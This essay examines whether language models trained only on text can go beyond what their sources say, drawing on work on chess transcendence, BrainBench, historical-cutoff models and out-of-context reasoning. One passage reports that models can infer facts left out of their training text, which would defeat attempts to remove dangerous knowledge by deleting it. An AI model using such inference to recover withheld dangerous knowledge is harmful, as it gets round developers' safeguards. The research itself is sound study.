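If both worlds would produce the text with the same probability, the final fraction is 1 and reading the text gives no reason to favour either world. The reader may still favour the first world because people are usually right more often than wrong. That may be a good reason, but it has to come from outside the reports. More text helps only if it would differ between the two worlds, as an account of a proper trial would. Neither intelligence nor computing power can overcome this limit. It also applies to the medicine whose heart damage appears only after ten years.

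It is much harder to say how many scientific questions are like this. Yudkowsky proposed training a model on scientific papers up to 2010 and then asking it to write papers from their 2020 titles. In the comments on the LessWrong post, one person objected that nobody could work out the properties of a newly discovered species of bacteria from earlier papers or from first principles. Another replied that Darwin had inferred from the shape of an orchid that a moth with a very long proboscis existed. Both are right about their examples, because the orchid needed a pollinator that could reach its nectar, whereas many different bacteria would have been compatible with everything published by 2010. Even when the evidence favours one explanation, somebody has to think of it first. Philosophers call this step abduction, and experiments with old texts try to test it.

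### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that text leaves out something more basic, the meaning of the words. They imagine two English speakers on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one person's replies without seeing the islands. It cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. It manages small talk well, but when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only offer vague praise, because it has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with any object. It also can't help her when she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks.

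Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, and they argue that no quantity of text can supply this relation. They are clearly right in one respect. If there were a mirror image of our world, whose inhabitants used "left" for the side we call right, its libraries would contain exactly the same text as ours. A model trained only on that text could therefore never find out which side "left" refers to. It could still learn that the heart and the spleen are on the same side, because the text places both on the left.

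Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that a perfect model's probabilities reveal which sentences entail which others, if the writers follow certain principles of good communication. As *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) explains, the proof assumes that speakers try to be informative without using unnecessary words. Such speakers have little reason to add "Rex is a dog" after "Rex is a poodle", and this pattern of omissions reveals the entailment. The assumption is strong, because people often repeat themselves.

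Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, derive a limit in the other direction. They write M for the meaning a speaker intends, U for the words and C for the context, and split the uncertainty that the words leave about the meaning:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains even in context, and the second is the ambiguity that only context can resolve. They used the sum to calculate a ceiling on how often a reader of the words alone, even a perfect learner with infinite data, could recover the meaning. They tested it on about 900,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which leave out a pronoun that viewers can infer. The ceiling was about 93 per cent. The language models they tested did little better than the 85 per cent achieved by simply reading off the pronoun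 when it is there and guessing "I" when it is not.

However, Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as part of the context, and a language model can usually read that conversation. Their theorem limits what a sentence reveals by itself, but a whole library may reveal much more. Bender and Koller also concede that public code collections contain tests pairing a program's inputs with its outputs, and that a suitably equipped learner could use these tests to discover what the code does.

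The octopus argument is therefore stronger against the claim that a text-only model understands language than against the claim that it could produce new knowledge. The inference about two medicines and an enzyme depends on how statements relate to one another, so a model could draw it without connecting the word "enzyme" to anything in the world. A doctor who read the conclusion would know what it was about.

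### Observing and intervening

Text could also leave causes unsettled. Suppose hospital records show more falls among patients who take a sleeping pill. The pill may cause the falls, or frailty may cause both sleeplessness and falls. Both explanations can fit the same records, but they imply different results if doctors stopped prescribing the pill. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his theory of causation, places such questions on a ladder whose levels, from lowest to highest, are observing, intervening, and working out what would have happened if things had gone differently. Observations alone generally can't answer questions on the higher levels.

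Pearl no longer thinks that language models are limited to the first level, even though they only observe text. In a 2023 interview with Amstat News, he explained that "text may contain information on levels two and three". For example, anyone who reads the report of the randomised trial of fish oil learns what happened when somebody intervened. A contributor to a LessWrong discussion, *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, added that a model can learn decision-making by imitation as well as facts, and so can show causal reasoning without having acted during training.

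This reply seems correct, but it covers only interventions that people made and reported. To predict the effect of a new intervention, a reader has to assume that it will resemble the old ones in the relevant ways. Unlike an experimenter, a reader also can't run a test to decide between two explanations and has to rely on tests that others have already reported.

### The "Novelty Horizon" paper

Some researchers claim a much stricter limit. In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) argue that language models cannot generate valid scientific data beyond a formal boundary. They put a task beyond it if any of three conditions holds:

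- The task requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the region containing every training example and every weighted average of them.
- It requires causal reasoning that the correlations learned in training do not encode.
- It concerns information from after the training data ends.

The definition treats "beyond the Novelty Horizon" as equivalent to "the model cannot reliably perform" the task. It therefore assumes that a model must fail whenever one of the conditions holds, which a theorem would have to prove. The argument depends instead on two premises about how models work.

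According to the first premise, a model can only interpolate within the convex hull of its training data. Whether an output lies inside the hull depends on how text is represented as points in space, which Kimuya and colleagues don't specify. Suppose each text becomes a list of zeros and ones recording which token is at each position. Every text is then a corner of a high-dimensional cube, and no corner is an average of other corners. Any sentence that isn't in the training data therefore lies outside the hull, so a model leaves the hull whenever it writes a correct new sentence. A different representation might put nearly every text inside. Without an argument for a particular representation, we can infer little from the premise about what a model can discover.

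The second premise is that a model cannot plan, look ahead or backtrack within a single forward pass, the run of the network that produces one token. Even if this is true, a model that reasons at length makes thousands of passes and reads its own earlier tokens each time, so it can write down an attempt, find a mistake and start again. Finzi and colleagues found a related effect when they trained models to predict the result of applying a simple rule many times. With enough computing power, models that wrote out the intermediate states suddenly improved, probably because they had learned to simulate the rule exactly. Models that had to give the final state directly couldn't do this and relied on more complicated shortcuts.

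The condition about time comes closest to a real limit, because some later facts cannot be determined from earlier text. But it is too broad, since astronomers can calculate next year's eclipses from existing records.

Kimuya and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they asked a model of the GPT-5.2 class to write programs that generate data for a short circuit with diodes, then compared the output with real measurements. In the generated data, voltage and current obeyed Ohm's law to within about 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, because the program had calculated one from the other. The real measurements, which contained separate noise in each quantity, deviated by several thousandths of an ohm. When the model received the full experimental procedure, its data stayed below 0.3 volts and missed the range where the diodes matter.

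These are real failures, but the correct law for the circuit can be derived from existing texts, as Kimuya and colleagues do by combining Ohm's law with a textbook equation for diodes. The experiment shows that one model wrote poor simulations from particular prompts, but it can't show that no language model could have made the same derivation. Kimuya and colleagues couldn't derive the exact noise of their own sensor this way and had to measure it.

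### What a predictor knows and what it says

Even when the record settles a question, an ideal predictor may not give the right answer. After reading the 100 reports about dizziness, it can assign a 99.97 per cent probability to the medicine being the cause. If someone asks it to continue the list, it will still write "no" about 40 per cent of the time, because that is how often the next person would. If a hard medical question appears on what looks like a patients' forum, it will answer as a forum member would. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who has to guess which errors her character would make and then act them out, so her performance doesn't show that she is equally prone to error.

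Choosing the most probable answer every time, instead of sampling from the probabilities, might fix this. It would produce "yes" for the dizziness question, and the LessWrong post on superior text argues that a model can similarly write with less noise than its training data. But if most people would name Sydney as the capital of Australia, the most probable answer would be Sydney, which is wrong.

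Another remedy is to change the context, for example by asking the model to continue a medical paper dated 2040. A commenter on the same post pointed out that any text available today with a future date is probably fiction, so a good predictor would continue the paper as a present-day author imagining the future might.

A real model may also lack the hidden knowledge. If people reach a wrong answer through a common reasoning mistake, a model with limited computing power might predict that answer by following the same faulty steps, without working out the right one. Its answer alone would not show whether the model knew the right one, so alignment researchers treat getting a model to report what it knows (eliciting latent knowledge) as a separate problem.

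## Controlled experiments: models that outperform the people whose records they learned from

Chess is convenient for testing whether a model can beat everyone it learned from, because players have numerical ratings and websites record their games. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) started with about a billion human games from the website Lichess. They trained three small language models only on games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. The average player is rated around 1,500, according to Zhang and Malach's (2024) blog post about the study, so the first two models learned entirely from below-average players.

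Each model learned to predict the next character in a written list of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6". It never saw a board, the rules or anyone's rating, although the lists included the result of each game. To measure the models' strength, Zhang and colleagues had each play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three of its easier levels. A model lost the game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

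The models with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500, well above anyone in their training data. The model with the limit of 1,500 did no better than the players it learned from. The first two models outplayed their sources only at low temperatures. Temperature controls how a model turns its probabilities into a choice of move. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts a player would. Near zero, it almost always plays the most probable move.

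### How a copy of weak players can beat them

Suppose ten players face the same position. Each finds the best move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise makes an error that no other player makes. Across all ten, the best move is played 40 per cent of the time and each of the ten errors 6 per cent. A model that chooses moves in these proportions finds the best move 40 per cent of the time, as the players do, while a model that always plays the most common move finds it every time.

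Temperatures between 0 and 1 give results in between. In the usual formula, a temperature of τ replaces each probability P with one proportional to P^(1/τ). At τ = 0.5, the model squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so the best move now has a probability of

0.4² / (0.4² + 10 × 0.06²) ≈ 0.82

If all ten players make the same error, however, that error has a probability of 60 per cent, and the model that always plays the most common move is always wrong. The switch happens abruptly between six and seven players. An error that six players share has a probability of 36 per cent, which is below the best move's 40 per cent, but an error that seven share has a probability of 42 per cent.

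Zhang and colleagues proved general versions of these claims. Suppose that a model perfectly copies the mixture of k players, whose average scores are R₁ to R_k. Its own average score is then

R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k

which can't be higher than the best player's. They also proved that a low enough temperature beats the best player if, and only if, always choosing the most probable move does. The proofs assume unlimited training data, test positions of a kind that also occur in training, and an equal chance that any of the players supplied the move in a given position.

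Real chess doesn't fit these assumptions well. After about fifteen moves most positions are new, so the training data contain no human moves from them to count as votes. The model has to judge these positions by their resemblance to old ones.

The improvement seems to come from removing occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the 1,000-limit model's chances of winning at each point in 100 games. Lowering the temperature raised the average estimate only from 37.8 to 40.0 per cent, but it raised the estimate by more than five percentage points in some positions.

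To explain the failure at 1,500, they suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, whereas a 1,500 player does not resemble a 2,000 player who makes random mistakes. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the players' choices did vary less in the data with the higher rating limit. This explanation is plausible, but three datasets are too few to test it well. A small model playing without a board might also have reached its own limit at about 1,500, regardless of whose games it learned from.

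In the chess study, the model outperformed the individual players it learned from only when those players were weak. It played about as well as an ordinary human, whereas programs that learn by playing against themselves are far stronger than any person. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise.

### Is it only averaging?

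Critics thought that the word "transcendence" made a familiar effect sound mysterious. Psychologists have known for decades that a simple statistical formula built to predict experts' judgments can outperform those experts, because it leaves out their inconsistency. Nobody concludes that the formula has discovered something about the world. The objection is fair for the chess result, and the failure at 1,500 supports it, since averaging should stop helping once the remaining errors are ones the players share.

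Models can also outperform their sources in ways other than averaging. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways to do better than the sources. The first, denoising, removes random errors. The second, selection, answers each question as the relevant specialist would, so that one model can discuss both cryptography and international law. The third, generalisation, combines what different specialists know to answer a question that none of them could.

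They tested all three on a network of invented facts. Its structure came from a real database, but the people, places and occupations had fictional names, so the facts could not have been in any model's earlier training data. Simulated experts each knew some of the facts and wrote paragraphs of sentences such as "The {relation} of {head} is {tail}", with the blanks filled in. The researchers then trained a language model on these paragraphs and asked it to complete the facts.

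In the denoising test, each expert knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned from 100 such experts and completed over 80 per cent of the facts correctly when it always chose the most probable answer. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The experts' errors were independent by design, which made conditions close to ideal for averaging.

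Selection can work even when most people share a mistake. Suppose nine people misunderstand a law in the same way and one lawyer understands it. If each writes about it once, the mistake wins by nine to one, but if the lawyer writes about it twenty times, the correct version wins by twenty to nine. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model which copies their combined writing can beat both only if

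E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here r_a is how well expert a answers a question, g_a is the probability that a piece of writing on that question comes from a, and E is the average over questions. The better-informed expert has to write more on the questions where the difference in knowledge matters. A model that copies their writing faithfully can then outperform both experts, even without low-temperature sampling, because it no longer gives them equal weight on every question.

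In the test of selection, each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts. With enough experts who wrote mostly about what they knew, the model reached almost perfect accuracy, but it did worse when they wrote more about what they didn't know. The experts' errors seem to have been random here too, so averaging may have contributed to the result. On the real internet, people write a great deal about things they don't understand, though how much surely varies by topic.

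### Combining facts that no single expert had

Generalisation is closer to the example of the two medicines and the enzyme. Abreu and colleagues asked a model for two-step facts, such as the birthplace of a person's employer, where one expert knew the employer and another knew the birthplace. The model was larger, with a billion parameters (adjustable weights). None of the experts made errors. The training text included up to 80,000 examples of two-step facts, but a single expert could have worked out each one.

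The model learned the separate facts almost perfectly, but when it had to answer at once, it got only 34 per cent of the new combinations right, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing strategy. More examples of two-step facts steadily improved its score, and rewording the paragraphs raised it to 37 per cent. When the model wrote down the intermediate step first, it got over 60 per cent right.

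This shows that a model can exceed the explicit record, but also that it can learn every sentence of a text and still miss much of what follows from it. The test specified which two relations to combine, whereas Swanson had to notice that work on fish oil was relevant to Raynaud's syndrome. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme leaves out what they call "skill discovery".

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave their models less guidance. They trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chatbot model, on thousands of statements about the distance and direction between real cities and places with names such as "City 50337". Five of these places were real cities with their names replaced. The researchers added noise to the distances and left out every known city within 2,000 kilometres of each renamed city. They then asked the model which city each place was, without showing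 it the statements again or letting it reason in writing. On average it named the right city 56 per cent of the time. It could also use what it had inferred to answer questions about the local food, giving the right dish an average probability of 57 per cent when the alternatives were dishes from neighbouring countries.

In another test, each model learned from individual flips of a coin that landed heads either 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Telling these coins apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models were not very accurate when asked for the bias directly, but the researchers could use the probabilities the models gave to identify the right coin in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4. In a third test, models that had seen only a function's inputs and outputs could often write its definition, such as x + 14, but they struggled with more complicated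 functions.

GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt instead of training it on them. This suggests that the models made the inference during training, rather than recalling the examples and working out the answer when asked. If so, a model could hold a conclusion that appears neither in its training text nor in any written reasoning. This interested Treutlein and colleagues because developers might try to keep dangerous knowledge from a model by deleting it from the training text.

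These inferences also go beyond the explicit record, though not beyond human ability, since anyone with a map could have identified the cities. The researchers had concentrated the evidence in special datasets, whereas ordinary text would scatter it among millions of irrelevant documents. In 2024, they thought the models of the time were unlikely to manage the more complex inferences that would matter for safety. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and both are now old.

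Making connections between documents can also produce errors. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested five language models and found that the same mechanism produced both correct and false inferences. The models quickly learned to associate a fact with an implication, whether or not one caused the other. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a case from earlier work in which a model that had learned to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to act as if it came from the nineteenth century in other respects too. Such names do suggest a nineteenth-century speaker, but they are poor evidence of the present date.

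A text-only learner has some protection against false inferences if later text shows which of its sources were right. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models first read claims from several sources and then read text that agreed with some sources' claims and contradicted others'. The models absorbed more from the sources that had proved reliable. This partly answers the worry that a text-only learner can't check its sources, but it works only when somebody has written down how things turned out.

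### Predicting text and predicting experiments

Even small language models are better than people at predicting the next token, the task they are pretrained on. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) paid 60 people to guess the next token in passages from the web. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-3, a leading model of 2020. A model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and did no better than the rest.

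People may have been held back by unfamiliarity with how models divide text. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, but this filter also removed many rare names, which models may know better than people do, so the researchers could not tell whether unfamiliarity was the reason. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may win because they store more general knowledge than a person does. The experiment therefore shows models outperforming individuals only at predicting what people write. Small models of the time that beat people at this task still wrote less coherent text than people did.

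*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) uses a test called BrainBench, which consists of 200 pairs of abstracts, the summaries at the start of scientific papers. Each pair contains an abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and a copy in which a neuroscientist changed the result, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases", but kept the background and methods. Human experts had to pick the real abstract. For the models, the researchers checked which version gave the lower average loss, meaning that the model predicted its wording better.

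The models chose correctly 81.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 63.4 per cent for the 171 human experts. Those who rated their own expertise on the topic most highly were right 66.2 per cent of the time. Base models did better than versions trained further for conversation, so the ability seems to come from predicting text. Models were also more likely to be right when they assigned one version a much higher probability than the other.

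The results were already in print, so the models' training data might have included them, but Luo and colleagues found no sign of this. The models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, though the earlier papers were more likely to have appeared online before training ended. The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers that did not include the test items, and it too beat the experts. Other researchers have trained models only on historical texts written before a chosen date, which gives a similar safeguard.

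It is less clear what the models relied on. They did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the altered results, so they were not just spotting clumsy edits. But scientists write their abstracts after they know the results, and the way they introduce a question may hint at the answer. A model very sensitive to wording could benefit from such hints more than a human reader, and it would lose that benefit on experiments nobody had done yet.

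A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), found that models trained on text written backwards also did very well on BrainBench, so the patterns they use don't depend on reading an argument in order. The correlation between which questions models and experts found difficult was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another.

BrainBench is good evidence that models can exceed the average expert, and probably most experts, at this task. It is also some evidence that they can exceed the explicit record, because the literature gave reason to expect the right results without stating them. The models had only two options to choose from and were still wrong almost a fifth of the time, so it would be generous to say that they knew the results in advance.

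*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict which of two AI research ideas would work better, which is closer to what a scientist would want to know than earlier tests were. Ordinary models did no better than chance, even when they could search earlier papers. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it search. On 45 pairs of ideas about language models, it chose correctly 64.4 per cent of the time, while the majority vote of five experts was right 48.9 per cent of the time. That is 29 correct answers against 22, so luck could explain much of the difference. The system also scored 63.6 per cent on a small set of unpublished projects, where remembering the results or reading a revealing abstract could not have helped it in the same way.

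On harder questions, the models' advantage over experts largely disappears. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, many of which require a number or an explanation instead of a choice. Models from 2025 and earlier were right 14 to 26 per cent of the time, and human experts about 20 per cent. The experts were much better than the models at judging which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on the questions they thought least predictable to about 80 per cent on those they thought most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20 per cent however predictable they rated the question. Models were well calibrated in BrainBench, but that study calculated their confidence from their probabilities, whereas SciPredict asked them to state it. A model's probabilities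 may contain information that is missing from its answers.

Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, tested newer models on experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. The models had to rank materials, molecules or conditions by a measured result. A perfect ranking scored 1, and random rankings averaged 0. The models could search the web, run simulations and work for up to eight hours, so they were not text-only models. On the 100 tasks from published studies, the best average among models that completed every task was 0.431. The highest average overall was 0.478, from a model that completed only 44 tasks because a safety filter stopped the rest. On 16 tasks from unpublished laboratory work, twelve of the thirteen combinations of model and settings did significantly better than chance.

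The models' success varied greatly even between two properties of the same kind of battery fluid. All thirteen scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when ranking fluids by how well they conduct electricity, but between −0.55 and 0.07 when ranking them by the range of voltages they can withstand. Existing chemistry presumably settles most of the first ranking. The literature may not settle the second, or the models may have missed what it implies, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

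Across the published tasks, the models' rankings correlated more with one another (0.52 on average) than with the measurements (0.33). The models often relied on the same simple assumptions about how one quantity rises or falls with another. Taking a vote among them would therefore do little to improve accuracy, as with the ten chess players who share an error.

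## Historical-cutoff experiments: whether a model that has read only old texts can reach later discoveries

Unpublished results make a clean test of prediction, but researchers have few available, and there are many more past discoveries to test with. A developer can train a model only on text written before a certain date and then ask it for something that people discovered later. If the training data contains no later text, the model can't have reached a right answer by remembering the discovery.

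In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. According to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, several teams have since tried to build historical models and test them on later science.

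These teams train new models because telling a present-day model to answer as if it were 1930 doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is connected to the question only through cause and effect (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026, *Time Machine Experiments*).

### Three models of the past

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built Machina Mirabilis, also called GPT-1900, from text written before 1900. He gave it observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but doesn't give each one more energy, which is hard to explain if light is a wave. In 1905, Einstein proposed that light comes in separate packets. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's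 idea. But 张 reports that the model failed in most cases, and that it mostly imitated how old texts discuss physics without understanding how the phenomena were related.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present talkie, a larger model trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. One test was computer programming, since nobody had written a program for a digital computer by then. They showed the model a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked it to write another. It had 100 attempts at each problem and passed if at least one was correct. Every correct program was either a single line, such as one that added two numbers, or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt included a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and talkie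 wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

The decoder is a modest achievement, but it suggests that the model had some grasp of what it means to undo an operation and applied it in a notation invented after its texts were written. Models trained on the modern web did far better, but they had read a great deal of code, so the comparison doesn't show that they reason better. Levine and colleagues also found that their historical models' performance on this task improved slowly but steadily as model size increased.

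The third model, TypewriterLM, has a cutoff of 1913. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested it on language, school science and historical events, but did not ask it to make a scientific discovery. They ran some of the same tests on the other two models, so all three can be compared.

| | GPT-1900 | TypewriterLM | talkie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text ends | before 1900 | 1913 | 1930 |
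| Parameters | 3.3 billion | 7.2 billion | 13 billion |
| Tokens of historical text | 22 billion | 54 billion | 260 billion |
| Easier school science questions | 36.7% | 43.3% | 55.8% |
| Harder school science questions | 23.9% | 27.9% | 35.6% |
| Events before the cutoff recalled with the right year | 5.6% | 6.2% | 34.5% |

The science scores are for the base models, and the recall scores are for versions trained further to answer questions. The science questions are multiple choice, usually with four options, so GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder set. A modern model with only 4 billion parameters scored 51.6 per cent on that set. A model that struggles with school science is unlikely to discover quantum mechanics, whatever its training texts contain.

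Modern wording explains some of the gap. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues had a modern model rewrite part of a test about everyday activities, such as cooking and fishing, in the prose of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent, while the modern model's fell from 66.2 to 54.0 per cent. Testing a model trained on old texts in today's English may therefore underestimate its knowledge.

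### What surprise at later events measures

Levine and colleagues also tested talkie on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature. They measured how surprising each description was to the model by dividing the total pretraining loss on it by its length in bytes.

Surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those in the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off. On a set of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, TypewriterLM and other historical models showed a similar rise around their own cutoffs, while a modern model's surprise stayed roughly flat.

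This would be expected if the cutoffs mostly worked, but it doesn't prove that they did. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a Classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840 on histories that describe events year by year on both sides of that date. Surprise at the later years also rose in models whose training text did not end in 1840, including one whose training collection contained the history used in the test. The rise can therefore come from something other than the cutoff, such as a closer match between the model's texts and the earlier part of the history.

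Low surprise also doesn't show that a model would have thought of an event itself. A model could find a sentence about a new treaty unsurprising because old newspapers are full of treaties. High surprise is ambiguous too, since a description of a moon landing may surprise a 1930 model because of the event or because of words such as "astronaut". These measurements could still show how quickly forecasts get worse with distance from the cutoff, which is one of Levine and colleagues' aims.

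### Leaks, modern teachers and helpful questions

When somebody asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who was first elected in 1932, and listed several of his laws. Text from 1930 could not have contained these facts, so the training data must have included later text. 张 reports that the model could also sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

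Later text gets into the training data because libraries don't always date documents the way a model's developer needs. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to multi-volume publications. The catalogue could date every volume by the year of the first, so a volume from the 1960s could pass as a text from before 1913. Scanning is another risk, because some modern software for reading scanned pages uses AI models that can insert present-day facts into an old document. Talkie's developers used older software to avoid this, though it misread more words.

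Luo, Shinnick and colleagues found few leaks when they asked the models about events after their cutoffs. Even under a lenient standard, the worst result was 0.9 per cent of 1,025 events. But TypewriterLM could give a correct account and date for only 6.2 per cent of the events before its cutoff, which its training texts should have covered. A model that retains so little of its training text could have been trained on a good deal of material about later events without this test detecting it. It might also have absorbed later attitudes or ways of thinking, which questions about events would not detect.

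Training after the first stage can also bring in modern knowledge, because developers now usually use a modern language model to write the examples of good answers. According to Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, GPT-1900 learned from answers that a modern model had written freely. For TypewriterLM, they allowed only answers whose words came from a passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". A modern model still wrote the first 1,000 questions, though people checked them for later knowledge.

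GPT-1900 also went through reinforcement learning. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the published description of one version, lists four stages:

1. pretraining on text from before 1900
2. more pretraining on physics texts
3. training on examples of questions and answers about physics
4. reinforcement learning on observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics

This version scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and the best-performing version was a later one that also came from reinforcement learning.

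Only the first two stages resemble the training of a text-only model. An explanation of the photoelectric effect can't be checked automatically the way a mathematical proof can, so the scores in the fourth stage have to come from a judgment about what counts as good reasoning. A judge who knows modern physics will tend to prefer answers closer to it, even if the judge never states the right theory. Over many rounds, the model could learn to give such answers. Success by such a model would therefore be weak evidence about what the old texts contained, while failure would be more informative because it happened despite the judge's help.

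The prompts also helped the model. A physicist in 1899 had to decide which of thousands of puzzling observations mattered, and most turned out to have dull explanations. GPT-1900 received the ones that led to new theories, with the hint that existing physics could not explain them, so the prompts did not test its ability to choose a problem, which is a large part of research. For general relativity, Hla also supplied Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an accelerating lift, which contains much of the discovery.

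### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that today's language models could not invent general relativity even with everything Einstein knew. Zahavy starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to a friend. In the diagram, a scientist jumps from experience to a set of axioms, deduces their consequences, and compares them with experience.

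Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a known rule to a case to get the result. Induction derives a rule from many cases and their results. Abduction starts with a surprising result and proposes an explanation, possibly a new rule.

The axioms of a new theory can't come from deduction, because deduction starts from them. Zahavy argues that Einstein's axioms couldn't have come from induction either, because the observations gave almost no reason to abandon Newton. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's resistance to being pushed matches the pull of gravity on it, as Newton's theory assumed. The one known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learned only by reducing its prediction errors would have had very little error to learn from.

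Einstein instead imagined someone in a closed box that is accelerating through empty space. Objects the person drops all seem to fall to the floor at the same rate, as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. Zahavy thinks this step depended on a physical sense of what falling and being pushed feel like. He calls language models "structurally incapable" of this step because they have only words, and proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act and see what happens.

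Zahavy thinks a modern model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the final equations. It might even have avoided the mistake of 1913, when Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them, wrongly believing that the equations conflicted with Newton's law for weak gravity. The mistake delayed them by two years. Zahavy's argument is therefore compatible with the proofs that AI systems have since produced, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) mentions.

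The historical part of the argument is convincing, since nobody could have derived general relativity from a table of planetary positions in 1907, but the extension to language models is much weaker. A model trained on the physics library of 1907 learns to predict what physicists wrote, not where planets will be. That text includes their doubts about Newton, their failed attempts to explain anomalies, and many examples of people proposing new hypotheses. The loss on it would be far from zero, and a model might reduce it partly by getting better at proposing hypotheses. A model trained by induction may therefore not be limited to induction.

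The claim about physical feeling is also hard to assess. People had written at length about falling, about being pressed into a seat, and about heavy and light bodies falling equally fast. Perhaps no description can replace the sensation, but Zahavy doesn't show this. Einstein reported that words played no role in his thinking, but others might reach the same discovery differently. Direct tests of abduction are new. Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann introduced one in July 2026 in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*. Their title is pessimistic about the models, but they describe the ability as "poorly understood".

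Zahavy's account also raises a problem for Hassabis's choice of date. Einstein had the idea about falling in 1907 and published it in a review article that winter. A complete library of physics up to 1911 would contain the idea Zahavy considers the jump, so a model that went on to derive the theory would mainly show the ability he already grants. A cutoff of 1906 would test Zahavy's claim better.

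### Planets without gravity

The example of Tycho Brahe's journal suggests that a system that predicts well will discover the law behind its data. An earlier experiment tested this with simulated planets.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the kind of neural network used in most language models, to predict the next position. Its training data included no human text. The model's predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

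Sendhil Mullainathan and his co-workers then tested whether the model had found Newton's law, according to which the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

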